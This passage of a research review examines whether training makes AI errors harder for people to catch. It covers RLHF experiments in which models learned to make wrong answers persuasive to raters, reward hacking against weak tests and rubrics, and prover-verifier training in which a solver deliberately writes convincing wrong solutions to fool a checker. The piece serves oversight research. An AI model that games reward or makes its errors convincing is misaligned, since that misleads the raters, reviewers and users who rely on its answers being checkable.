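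So the reading result mostly describes a special case, in which a model that cannot find the right answer is rewarded for sounding right and its wrong answers become more convincing. The result still shows that people can miss such errors, since raters accepted 65 to 70% of the wrong answers even with the full passage available. But it is poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

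Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human rating, so nobody knows how convincing their improved model's remaining errors were. They argue that exploiting the reward model is probably a precondition for misleading people, and they define exploitation as reward going up while accuracy goes down. But a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more persuasive. Suppose raters' miss rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. With errors falling from 51% to 28% of answers, undetected errors would have fallen from about 24 to about 20 per 100 answers, leaving users better off overall even though each error was harder to catch.

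Another of their runs has the same limitation. They kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full stories again, and accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. By their definition, the exploitation had disappeared. But a model that earns more reward without becoming more accurate may well be writing more persuasive arguments, and only human raters could show whether it was. The run does show that the drop in accuracy depended on the particular model or prompts.

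The critique does less to undermine the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The length limit may have encouraged dense code, which could partly explain why the programs became harder to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the limit does not obviously explain why wrong programs started to pass the raters' tests. The critics did not rerun this part of the experiment.

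### The two simple tests

Another objection is that the reward for programs used only two simple tests, a weak standard that a model might be expected to exploit, and that a serious developer would use more. Wen and colleagues can answer that they were imitating people, who also used two or three simple tests, and that the correlations support the imitation. The experiment is therefore more relevant to training on human verdicts about code than to training on a thorough set of tests, which is closer to their control.

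Even weak tests don't always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 short programming tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests accepted many programs that failed the larger set, and in the main experiment nearly half of these were actually wrong. But such programs did not become more common over 400 training steps. On new tasks, the models trained with weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind the others, and Zhang estimated that the gap was likely no more than 0.75 points. The models had been producing the same wrong programs before training.

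Zhang used even smaller models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and no human raters, and makes no claims about larger models or longer training. The difficulty of the tasks may explain the contrast with Wen and colleagues. The APPS problems were hard enough that the starting model solved only about 35% of them, so passing two simple tests was often much easier than finding a correct solution. The reading experiment was an extreme case of this, since the model rarely had the information it needed to be right. On easier tasks, a model can usually earn the reward by writing a correct program.

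If this explanation is correct, approval training would make errors harder to detect mainly on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Stronger models would have the same problem on harder tasks, where human raters are also likely to have more trouble. Testing this would require repeating the experiment at several levels of difficulty.

### Stronger models, longer checks and more skilled raters

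Llama 2 was released in 2023, and current models are far more capable. The effect could be weaker in current models, because they can more often earn approval by being right, or stronger, because they can also argue better for a wrong answer. As of December 2026, no replication with both stronger models and human raters seems to have been published.

There is little dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues accept this, and say it has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists hard-to-evaluate answers among the problems with training on human feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to over 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering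 (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). However, counting misleading phrases does not show how many errors a careful reader would catch.

The short time limits may have made the effect larger. Three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage properly, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before RLHF, they missed over 40% of the wrong answers. With half an hour, they could have read the story and answered the question themselves, and a persuasive argument would probably have mattered less. Wen and colleagues defend the limits by pointing out that much real feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on an answer. That supports applying the result to such feedback, but not to careful professional review.

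The format may have contributed too. Raters on the reading task saw one argument for one answer and no opposing argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the judges were AI models, one-sided arguments made judges accept both right and wrong answers more often. Adding an opponent who could object reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Wen and colleagues suggest studying whether human raters would do better if they had to identify specific errors instead of giving a single verdict.

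The comparisons did not separate stronger raters from weaker ones either. The programmers were experienced in Python, and some had taken part in programming competitions. An expert who can follow tangled code, or who tests large and unusual inputs from the start, would not depend on the checks that the model had learned to pass. Expertise might therefore reduce the miss rate both before and after RLHF, and might also reduce the difference between the two rates. But if a developer trained the next model on those experts' judgements, the training would reward whatever errors the experts still missed.

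## Solutions trained to be correct and solutions trained to be checkable

One alternative to training on human approval, which can produce convincing mistakes, is to reward models only for correct answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this with models from the GPT-4 family. The model they trained became much better at grade-school maths, but people became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. The researchers call this a loss of legibility, meaning that readers find it harder to check an output and find any errors. They then rewarded the model for solutions that a much weaker model could check. This kept the solutions legible, but the improvement in maths was only about half as large.

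### Rewarding only the final answer

The starting model had had light training on maths texts, including derivations written by people. The researchers trained it further with PPO, using a program to compare its final answers with the known ones. The reward did not depend on the intermediate steps. As training went on, the solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

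To measure legibility, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution, no calculator and no scratch paper, and had to guess if they ran out of time. One problem gave the weights of five animals relative to one another, and contractors had to confirm that the animals and their container weighed 260 pounds in total. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training and got no feedback. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

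The contractors could reliably judge the starting model's solutions. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from the trained model, especially for problems the model often got wrong. The paper plots their accuracy without stating the figures. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made "nearly twice as many errors" on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

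### Rewarding solutions that a weak model can check

The remedy involves a solver and a much smaller checker, which took roughly a thousandth as much computing power to pretrain. (The paper calls them the prover and the verifier.) Training takes place in rounds:

1. The checker sees right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right ones higher. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, like a reward model in RLHF, but the labels come from known answers instead of people's preferences.
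2. The solver practises on a separate set of problems. In half of its attempts, it should write correct solutions that the checker scores highly. In the other half, it should write incorrect solutions that the checker scores highly.
3. The solver's new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the checker, go into the checker's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original state, so only the data carries over.

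V′ is the checker's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch of attempts at the problem. When the solver is supposed to be correct and V′ is positive, it earns V′ for a correct solution and −V′ for an incorrect one. Any solution with a below-average score earns −1, even if it is correct.

The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the honest and misleading solutions came to differ in style, so the checker could learn to tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

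Together, the solver and checker should have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the solver's solutions are right and the checker accepts them. Soundness means the checker rejects every wrong solution that any model of the solver's kind could write. This is much more demanding than a low miss rate in ordinary use, because it also covers wrong solutions written to fool the checker.

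Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, a stable outcome exists exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes that the checker commits to a strategy first and that the solver, which can produce any solution, then responds as well as it can. Real language models do not meet these assumptions, so the experiment could only aim for approximate versions of the two properties.

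Over successive rounds, the solver got more problems right, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as they judged the starting model's solutions. Solutions rewarded for being wrong but convincing became harder for people to judge, although this result comes from a small pilot in which practice or fatigue may have affected people's judgments.

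The training used no human judgments, so it is somewhat surprising that people benefited at all. The size of the checker seems to matter. With a checker ten times smaller than the usual one, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. With a checker as large as the solver, the solver did well at maths but its solutions were hard to read. The researchers think a solver may predict the mistakes of a checker its own size too easily, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. A developer who used this method with a stronger solver would therefore still have to confirm with people that the solutions were legible.

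### What the reader gains and loses

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives solve rates of 80% for the model trained only on correctness and 60% for the one trained to be checkable. If the checkable model achieved half the gain of the correctness-only model, as OpenAI states, the starting model's solve rate would be about 40%.

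It isn't obvious which of the two trained models a reader should prefer. Half of the solutions in the human study were wrong, so the contractors' overall rate of mistakes was the average of their miss rate and their false rejection rate, which can't be separated using the published accuracy. Suppose both rates are 15% for the starting model and the checkable model, and the overall rate doubles to 30% for the model trained only on correctness. The miss rate for that model would be 45% if all the extra mistakes were misses, but it would stay at 15% if they were all false rejections, and the false rejection rate would rise to 45% instead.

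| Per 100 solutions | Right | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 34 | 9 |
| Correctness only, extra mistakes are misses | 80 | 68 | 9 |
| Correctness only, extra mistakes are false rejections | 80 | 44 | 3 |
| Trained to be checkable | 60 | 51 | 6 |

In this example, the model trained only on correctness does not get more errors past people than it did before, even though people have become twice as bad at judging its solutions. Whether it gets more or fewer errors past them than the checkable model does depends on which kind of mistake people make. The real numbers could be worse than those in the table, because people's judgement declined most on the problems where the model makes most of its errors.

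The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to training on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped that training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. If a model whose training stopped at 60% accuracy were as legible as the checkable one, the game would have gained nothing over stopping early on this dataset.

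The problems may not have been perfectly matched either. The researchers could only use problems for which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions in 128 attempts. As a model improves, the easiest problems drop out of that set, so harder problems could explain some of the decline in people's accuracy.

### Why another experiment found less harm

In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, training on true correctness raised the miss rate much less than training on imitations of human approval did. Much of the apparent conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' result comes from how the two teams measured people's judgement.

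Kirchner and colleagues counted verdicts on both right and wrong solutions, and their contractors had no "unsure" option. A rater who could not follow any of the solutions would be about 50% accurate by this method, but would have a miss rate of zero by Wen and colleagues' method if they always chose "unsure". Raters often chose "unsure" on Wen and colleagues' reading task, which fits this pattern, so the two experiments largely agree on that task.

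The programming task needs a different explanation, because raters' confidence became more accurate there. One likely reason is that the tests run the program the model wrote, so most lines affect whether it passes. Raters can also run it themselves. In a maths solution, only the final number affects the reward, so the rest can turn into gibberish without lowering the reward. Testing a program doesn't guarantee that its code is readable, though. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate their concern with a very efficient sorting program that few people could follow.

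The two kinds of training also seem to cause different problems. Training on approval made wrong answers look right, while training on correctness alone made both right and wrong answers hard to read. Hard-to-read answers are arguably less dangerous when the reader has time, since someone who can't follow a solution usually knows it and can ask for a better one, but a reader who has to decide within 45 seconds can't do that.

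### Whether newer models are harder to follow

Grade-school maths is now far below what leading models can do, but developers train reasoning models in a way that resembles the correctness-only experiment. These models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and much of their training rewards only the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that such training doesn't ensure that an outside checker can reach the same answer from the trace. But it also found that traces became more checkable during this training if the model had first learned from examples. So this training doesn't always make traces less legible, although Kirchner and colleagues' starting model had also learned from examples and its solutions still became unreadable.

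In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 84,396 traces from 12 openly available reasoning models. They gave small models the beginning of a correct trace, let them finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer portions. They call the small models' average success rate transfer utility, and it measures how much a weaker reader can get out of the trace.

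More accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to weaker models, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.39, and −0.37 after adjusting for length). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but ranked eleventh out of twelve for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy, at 70%, and first for transfer utility, so a capable model can write traces that help weaker models.

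Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether whole traces were correct. On competition maths, these checkers raised fewer false alarms and caught more errors when the traces came from models with higher transfer utility. On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, they raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. On graduate-level science, transfer utility made no difference once the researchers adjusted for length, probably because the checkers lacked the necessary knowledge. If people are similar, some of the harm from illegible reasoning will be that they reject correct work, and clearer writing will not always help them catch more errors.

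Human ratings provide some evidence too. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), separate groups of people rated traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and verifiably correct traces generated by an algorithm. They found the algorithm's traces the easiest to interpret and R1's the hardest, with the summaries and explanations in between. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that R1's traces took the most mental effort to read.

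These results suggest that newer models' reasoning can still be hard to follow. They are weaker evidence on whether people miss more errors as a result, because participants rated the traces for clarity and did not look for mistakes. Most users never see the full traces of the leading commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because the models' developers provide only summaries of the traces.

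### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their legibility tax was higher than necessary because the solver had to use the same text to work out the answer and explain it. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to write it up. Kim and Lee did this with a "translator" that rewrites a finished solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. They also objected to the earlier definition of completeness, because a model can fail at some problems and still give perfectly checkable solutions to others.

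Kim and Lee's solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single model that they trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of translation, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible cause of its low score. Their solver and translator were both Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, a small, old model. They observed that translation made the solutions shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people could judge the translations better.

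A translator could in principle make a wrong answer look better than the original reasoning did. Kim and Lee's reward gives it no credit for making the solver's wrong answers convincing, but this requires knowing the right answers during training. A full step-by-step solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake that a careful reader could find, whereas a summary can leave out the faulty step.

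## Physicians reviewing the answers of successive models

The reviewers so far were mostly lay people, contractors and students, who often had only seconds or minutes to judge an answer. OpenAI compared physicians with two generations of models for HealthBench, a medical benchmark it released in May 2025. Some physicians answered health questions without help, and others edited a model's answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians improved answers from the models of September 2024, and physicians without help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians. *HealthBench*, a summary from the DAIR.AI Academy, adds that physicians who saw the newer models' answers couldn't improve them.

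OpenAI scored the edited answers but didn't count the errors the physicians found, so the comparison doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. One would expect this pattern if the newer models' errors had become too subtle for experts, but the scores alone can't confirm that explanation.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, each ending with a question for the model to answer. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that they wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in total. According to TechRound, an answer earns up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give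 the scoring formula for HealthBench's successor, which uses the same kind of rubric. An answer's score is its total points, after penalties, divided by the points available from the positive criteria.

GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and OpenAI tested it by having physicians make the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements from 186 physicians. When several physicians applied the same criterion to the same answer, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another (55 to 75%, depending on the topic).

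Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but not when the medical question was unsettled. Health answers therefore often lack the clear gold labels that maths problems have. Whether a recommendation is an error may depend on facts about the patient that nobody has provided.

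GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers in the physician comparison. If it missed an error while answering, it might miss the same error while grading, and then a physician who corrected the error would get no credit.

### Why the edits may not have raised the score

By the benchmark's own standard, the newer models' answers still had plenty of room for improvement, which counts against the possibility that they contained little to fix. o3 scored 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but that still left two fifths of the available points unearned. o3's score also fell by a third when OpenAI counted only the worst of 16 answers to each question.

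The physicians may also have overlooked flaws or fixed ones that the rubric didn't cover. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising urgent care, 5 for listing warning signs and 5 for asking about other medicines, and deducts 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that does all four scores (20 − 8)/20 = 0.6. A physician who corrects the dose and changes nothing else raises the score to 1. One who corrects the dose but cuts everything except the advice to seek urgent care lowers it to 0.5, despite catching the only dangerous error. If the rubric doesn't cover the dose, correcting it doesn't change the score.

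Rubrics of this kind seem to favour long answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer answers met more of the criteria that reward an answer for including something. When the researchers trained a model on HealthBench rubrics, its answers became 1.7 times as long. The correlation doesn't prove that length itself earned the points, since a longer answer may also be more complete.

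Adjusting scores for answer length can change the ranking of models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) made this adjustment on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations. KMed-31B, a medical model, ranked ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the adjustment and behind both after it. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

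A preference for length can't fully explain why physicians improved the older answers but not the newer ones, because the rubrics were the same. A plausible explanation is that the older answers left out more of the content in the rubrics, so physicians could gain points by filling obvious gaps. With fewer gaps in the newer answers, physicians would have had less to add, even if they noticed errors just as well as before. OpenAI also points out that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers, so they may have had little practice at writing ones that score well on the rubrics.

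Researchers could settle this by having independent specialists mark the errors in each model's answers before other physicians edit the answers. The researchers could then count how many marked errors and how many correct statements the physicians removed.

### Physicians with unlimited time

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses conversations that clinicians had with models about their work. OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations and deliberately included a high proportion of difficult ones. In about a third of the cases, physicians had been trying to expose the models' weaknesses. For this benchmark, the physicians who wrote answers for comparison had unlimited time and could search the web.

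The physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals. By November 2026, *KMed-31B Technical Report* gave length-adjusted scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5, even with extended reasoning turned off.

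Haste therefore doesn't explain the physicians' lower score. The choice of grader might explain some of it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's own medical system scored 61.7 when GPT-5.4 graded it and 67.7 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. That difference is larger than the one between the physicians and GPT-5.4. (Both researchers work for the company that develops the system.)

HealthBench Professional doesn't repeat the editing comparison, because the physicians wrote these answers themselves instead of reviewing a model's. But if physicians leave things out even when they aren't rushed, they may not notice when a model leaves out the same things, much as people may overlook a fallacy they would commit themselves. They might still recognise an outright mistake, since noticing a wrong dose can be easier than writing a complete answer.

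### Errors in draft replies to patients

In a 2025 study, Joshua Biro and colleagues measured more directly how often physicians catch errors in model-written text. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

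On average, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 physicians missed each error, only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis, and one corrected all four drafts. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% said they were safe to use.

Many of the physicians who missed an error had still edited the draft. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, while at least 65% missed its error, so at least a fifth edited the text and left the error in. A physician can make a reply kinder or clearer without noticing that its diagnosis is wrong, which is another reason not to treat edits in the HealthBench comparison as evidence of detection.

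Four errors are too few to establish a general catch rate, and a misspelt drug name isn't typical of what current models get wrong. The published summaries don't give a false rejection rate, so it's unclear whether the physician who corrected all four drafts was more perceptive or just rewrote more. Because everyone reviewed the same drafts, the study didn't test whether a better model's errors would have been harder to catch. Most of the drafts were sound, which may have made the physicians less watchful.

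Still, the result affects how to interpret reassuring safety figures. Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had physicians test it in 6,924 conversations. They rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 with a reported problem. If the testers caught only a third of the problems, as in Biro and colleagues' study, the real number would be about 83, or 1.2%. Physicians who are asked to rate safety probably look harder than physicians who are answering messages, so the testers may well have missed a smaller share. At 1.2%, the error rate would still be low, but the testers would have missed two thirds of the unsafe or inaccurate responses.

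### Omissions and inventions in clinical documents

Physicians also check model-written summaries of medical records. *CARE* (2026) presents a tool for flagging errors in such summaries. In a small study within the paper, three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries alongside the original documents and had to mark important information that had been left out. In the 38 reviews without the tool, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average. One clinician found 70%, another 63% and the third 20%.

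These figures depend on GPT-5, which was used to determine what counted as an omission. The clinicians marked about 33 sentences per review, but GPT-5 labeled only 15% of those as omissions. Either the clinicians raised many false alarms or their judgment of what was important differed from GPT-5's labels. All three clinicians also co-authored the paper.

Without the tool, the clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the summaries' invented sentences. Some of those sentences may have disappeared by chance, because one clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch.

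Omissions will matter more if models keep making up less information, as the newer ones did in the stroke-care evaluation. They are already the most common error in notes drafted by AI scribes, which listen to consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86% of all errors.

It isn't settled whether people also find omissions harder to catch. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* states that they do. There is reason to expect this, since readers can see and question an invented symptom, but they will notice a missing allergy only if they know or look up the patient's history. However, Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's physicians caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. That study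 included only four faulty drafts, so it could easily have missed a difference.

Radiologists did better in two studies where the errors were easier to find or the task was to find them. Fox and colleagues cite twelve radiologists who caught an average of 62% of missing words in radiology reports, with individual results from 42 to 92%. These gaps could be detected from the reports alone. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists recorded an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four planted errors, a catch rate of roughly 70 to 90% if every recorded error was a planted one. They raised few false alarms, recording three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

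But reviewers who notice an error don't always consider it important. The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, yet the radiologists judged 71% of the fabrications they noticed to be insignificant. In ordinary practice, a clinician might notice such an error and still leave it in the record.

The standard for counting errors can matter as much as the reviewer. Fox and colleagues, who sell evaluation software, describe a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. Without a gold label independent of both, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap is errors the clinicians missed and how much is false alarms.

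### Experience and time

More experienced clinicians seem to resist bad advice better, though the clearest figures come from X-rays rather than text. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

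| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a test that included only correct suggestions would have hidden most of the benefit of experience. Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

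Discharge summaries at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, offer some evidence that senior doctors catch errors that junior doctors let through. Residents (doctors still in specialist training) edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries. The senior physicians who reviewed their work then flagged more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The hospital responded by linking each fact in a summary to its source, which should make summaries faster to check.

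Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, but the suggestions one group received contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the participants would have done even worse without the course.

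It's less clear how much extra time would help. The clinicians in *CARE* spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each unaided review, much longer than many raters in earlier experiments, and still missed half the omissions. The study didn't vary the time available, and the large differences between the three clinicians suggest that the choice of reviewer may matter more than a few extra minutes.

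## Programmers reviewing code written by models

A programmer can run a model's code to check it, which a physician can't do with a draft reply. Software projects keep collections of tests, small programs that give the code an input and compare its output with the right answer. The tests run in seconds or minutes, so part of the checking can be done without anyone reading the code.

Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. McAleese and colleagues illustrate this with a Python function that should return n separate empty lists, which a contractor changes so that it returns the same list n times. The result looks right when printed and passes a test that compares it with n empty lists. The fault appears only when another part of the program adds an item to one of the lists and the item turns up in all of them.

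Training may make errors that tests miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Epoch AI notes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that programs are easy to verify automatically, which makes programming a natural target for reinforcement learning. If developers reward a model for passing tests, the faults that tests reveal should become rare first. Suppose a model's error rate is e, tests reject a share t of its wrong programs, and reviewers miss a share m of the rest. The share of all programs with undetected errors is then e(1 − t)m. A better model has a lower e, but t may fall too, as it did when Wen and colleagues trained a model to pass two simple tests.

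### How much the tests leave to the reader

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the errors that remain after testing. Four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Each was an attempt to resolve one of 95 real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change.

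LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that reviewers rejected between half and two thirds of the models' test-passing changes, depending on the model. But they also rejected 32% of 47 changes by human programmers, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. METR adjusts for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rejection rate is still roughly half. The human baseline is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way because it comes from so few changes.

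METR's counts of test-passing changes also show how the split between errors caught by tests and errors caught by reviewers shifted. The table applies LeadDev's range to the oldest and newest models.

| Of 95 attempts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 65 | 32 |
| Passed the tests, but a maintainer would reject | 15–20 | 32–42 |
| Passed the tests, and a maintainer would accept | 10–15 | 21–31 |

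Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced fewer unacceptable changes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but roughly twice as many that only a reviewer could catch because they passed the tests. The tests caught about four fifths of the unacceptable changes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most half of those from Sonnet 4.5. This could happen even if no individual error became subtler, because when a model passes more tests, more of its changes reach the reviewer.

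Not all of the rejected changes were wrong. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was too verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions). The mix of reasons didn't shift steadily in one direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found functional faults in more of its test-passing changes, which fits the idea that errors are shifting to kinds that the tests don't catch. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to rejections for quality alone, and Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

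Breaking other code is the category closest to a fault that requires knowledge of the whole system, and METR doesn't single it out as growing from one model to the next. But maintainers could only report the faults they noticed. No one independently checked the changes they accepted, so the study can't measure what share of the faults they caught. If a newer model's bugs were subtle enough to get past the maintainers, its results would look better.

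Maintainers accepted more of the changes written by newer models, but the acceptance rate rose more slowly than the models' test scores. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points, and METR calls this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap between test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rate narrowed over time.

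The review was also somewhat artificial. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' tests and were only told that the changes had passed. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after feedback. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. Maintainers timed their reviews, but the main results concern their verdicts and don't show whether a newer model's changes took longer to check. The changes were also short, with the human versions altering an average of about 17 lines.

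Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail them. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one issue.

### How the bugs changed between two Claude models

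Comparing different models' solutions to the same tasks can help show whether the bugs themselves have changed. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks and analyzed the solutions with SonarQube, which checks code against about 550 rules without running it. All three work for Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, and they conclude that AI-written code needs this kind of analysis. They therefore have an interest in finding many faults, but less of an interest in making a new Claude model look worse than an old one.

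| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed tests | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Lines of code | 288,126 | 370,816 |
| Lines of comments | 56,459 | 20,051 |
| Flagged bugs | 352 | 423 |
| Flagged bugs per 1,000 lines | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Share of bugs with the highest severity | 7.1% | 13.7% |
| Share that were control-flow mistakes | 23.6% | 14.8% |
| Share that were resource leaks or similar | 8.4% | 15.1% |
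| Share that involved concurrency | 1.4% | 9.8% |

The mix of bugs changed in the direction one would expect if errors were becoming harder to find by testing. Running a program on a few inputs will often expose a control-flow mistake, such as a condition that is always true. Concurrency bugs arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, which may happen only once in many runs. The number of flagged concurrency bugs rose from about 5 to about 41. A resource leak, such as a file that the program opens and never closes, does no visible harm until the program has been running for a while.

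The rise in severity is less alarming than it looks, because 54 of Sonnet 4's roughly 58 bugs of the highest severity break the same rule, against leaving files and connections open. A Java programmer can learn to look for this mistake, and the tool finds it automatically. The reported share of security vulnerabilities with the highest severity also rose, from 56.0% to 59.6%, but that could easily be chance, with only 116 and 141 vulnerabilities to compare.

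The study also provides little evidence about faults that require knowledge of a whole system, because each solution was a single file and SonarQube can flag only patterns that its rules describe. If Sonnet 4 had misunderstood a task in some unusual way, SonarQube would probably not have detected the error. The study didn't have programmers review the solutions, so it's unclear which of the flagged bugs they would have missed.

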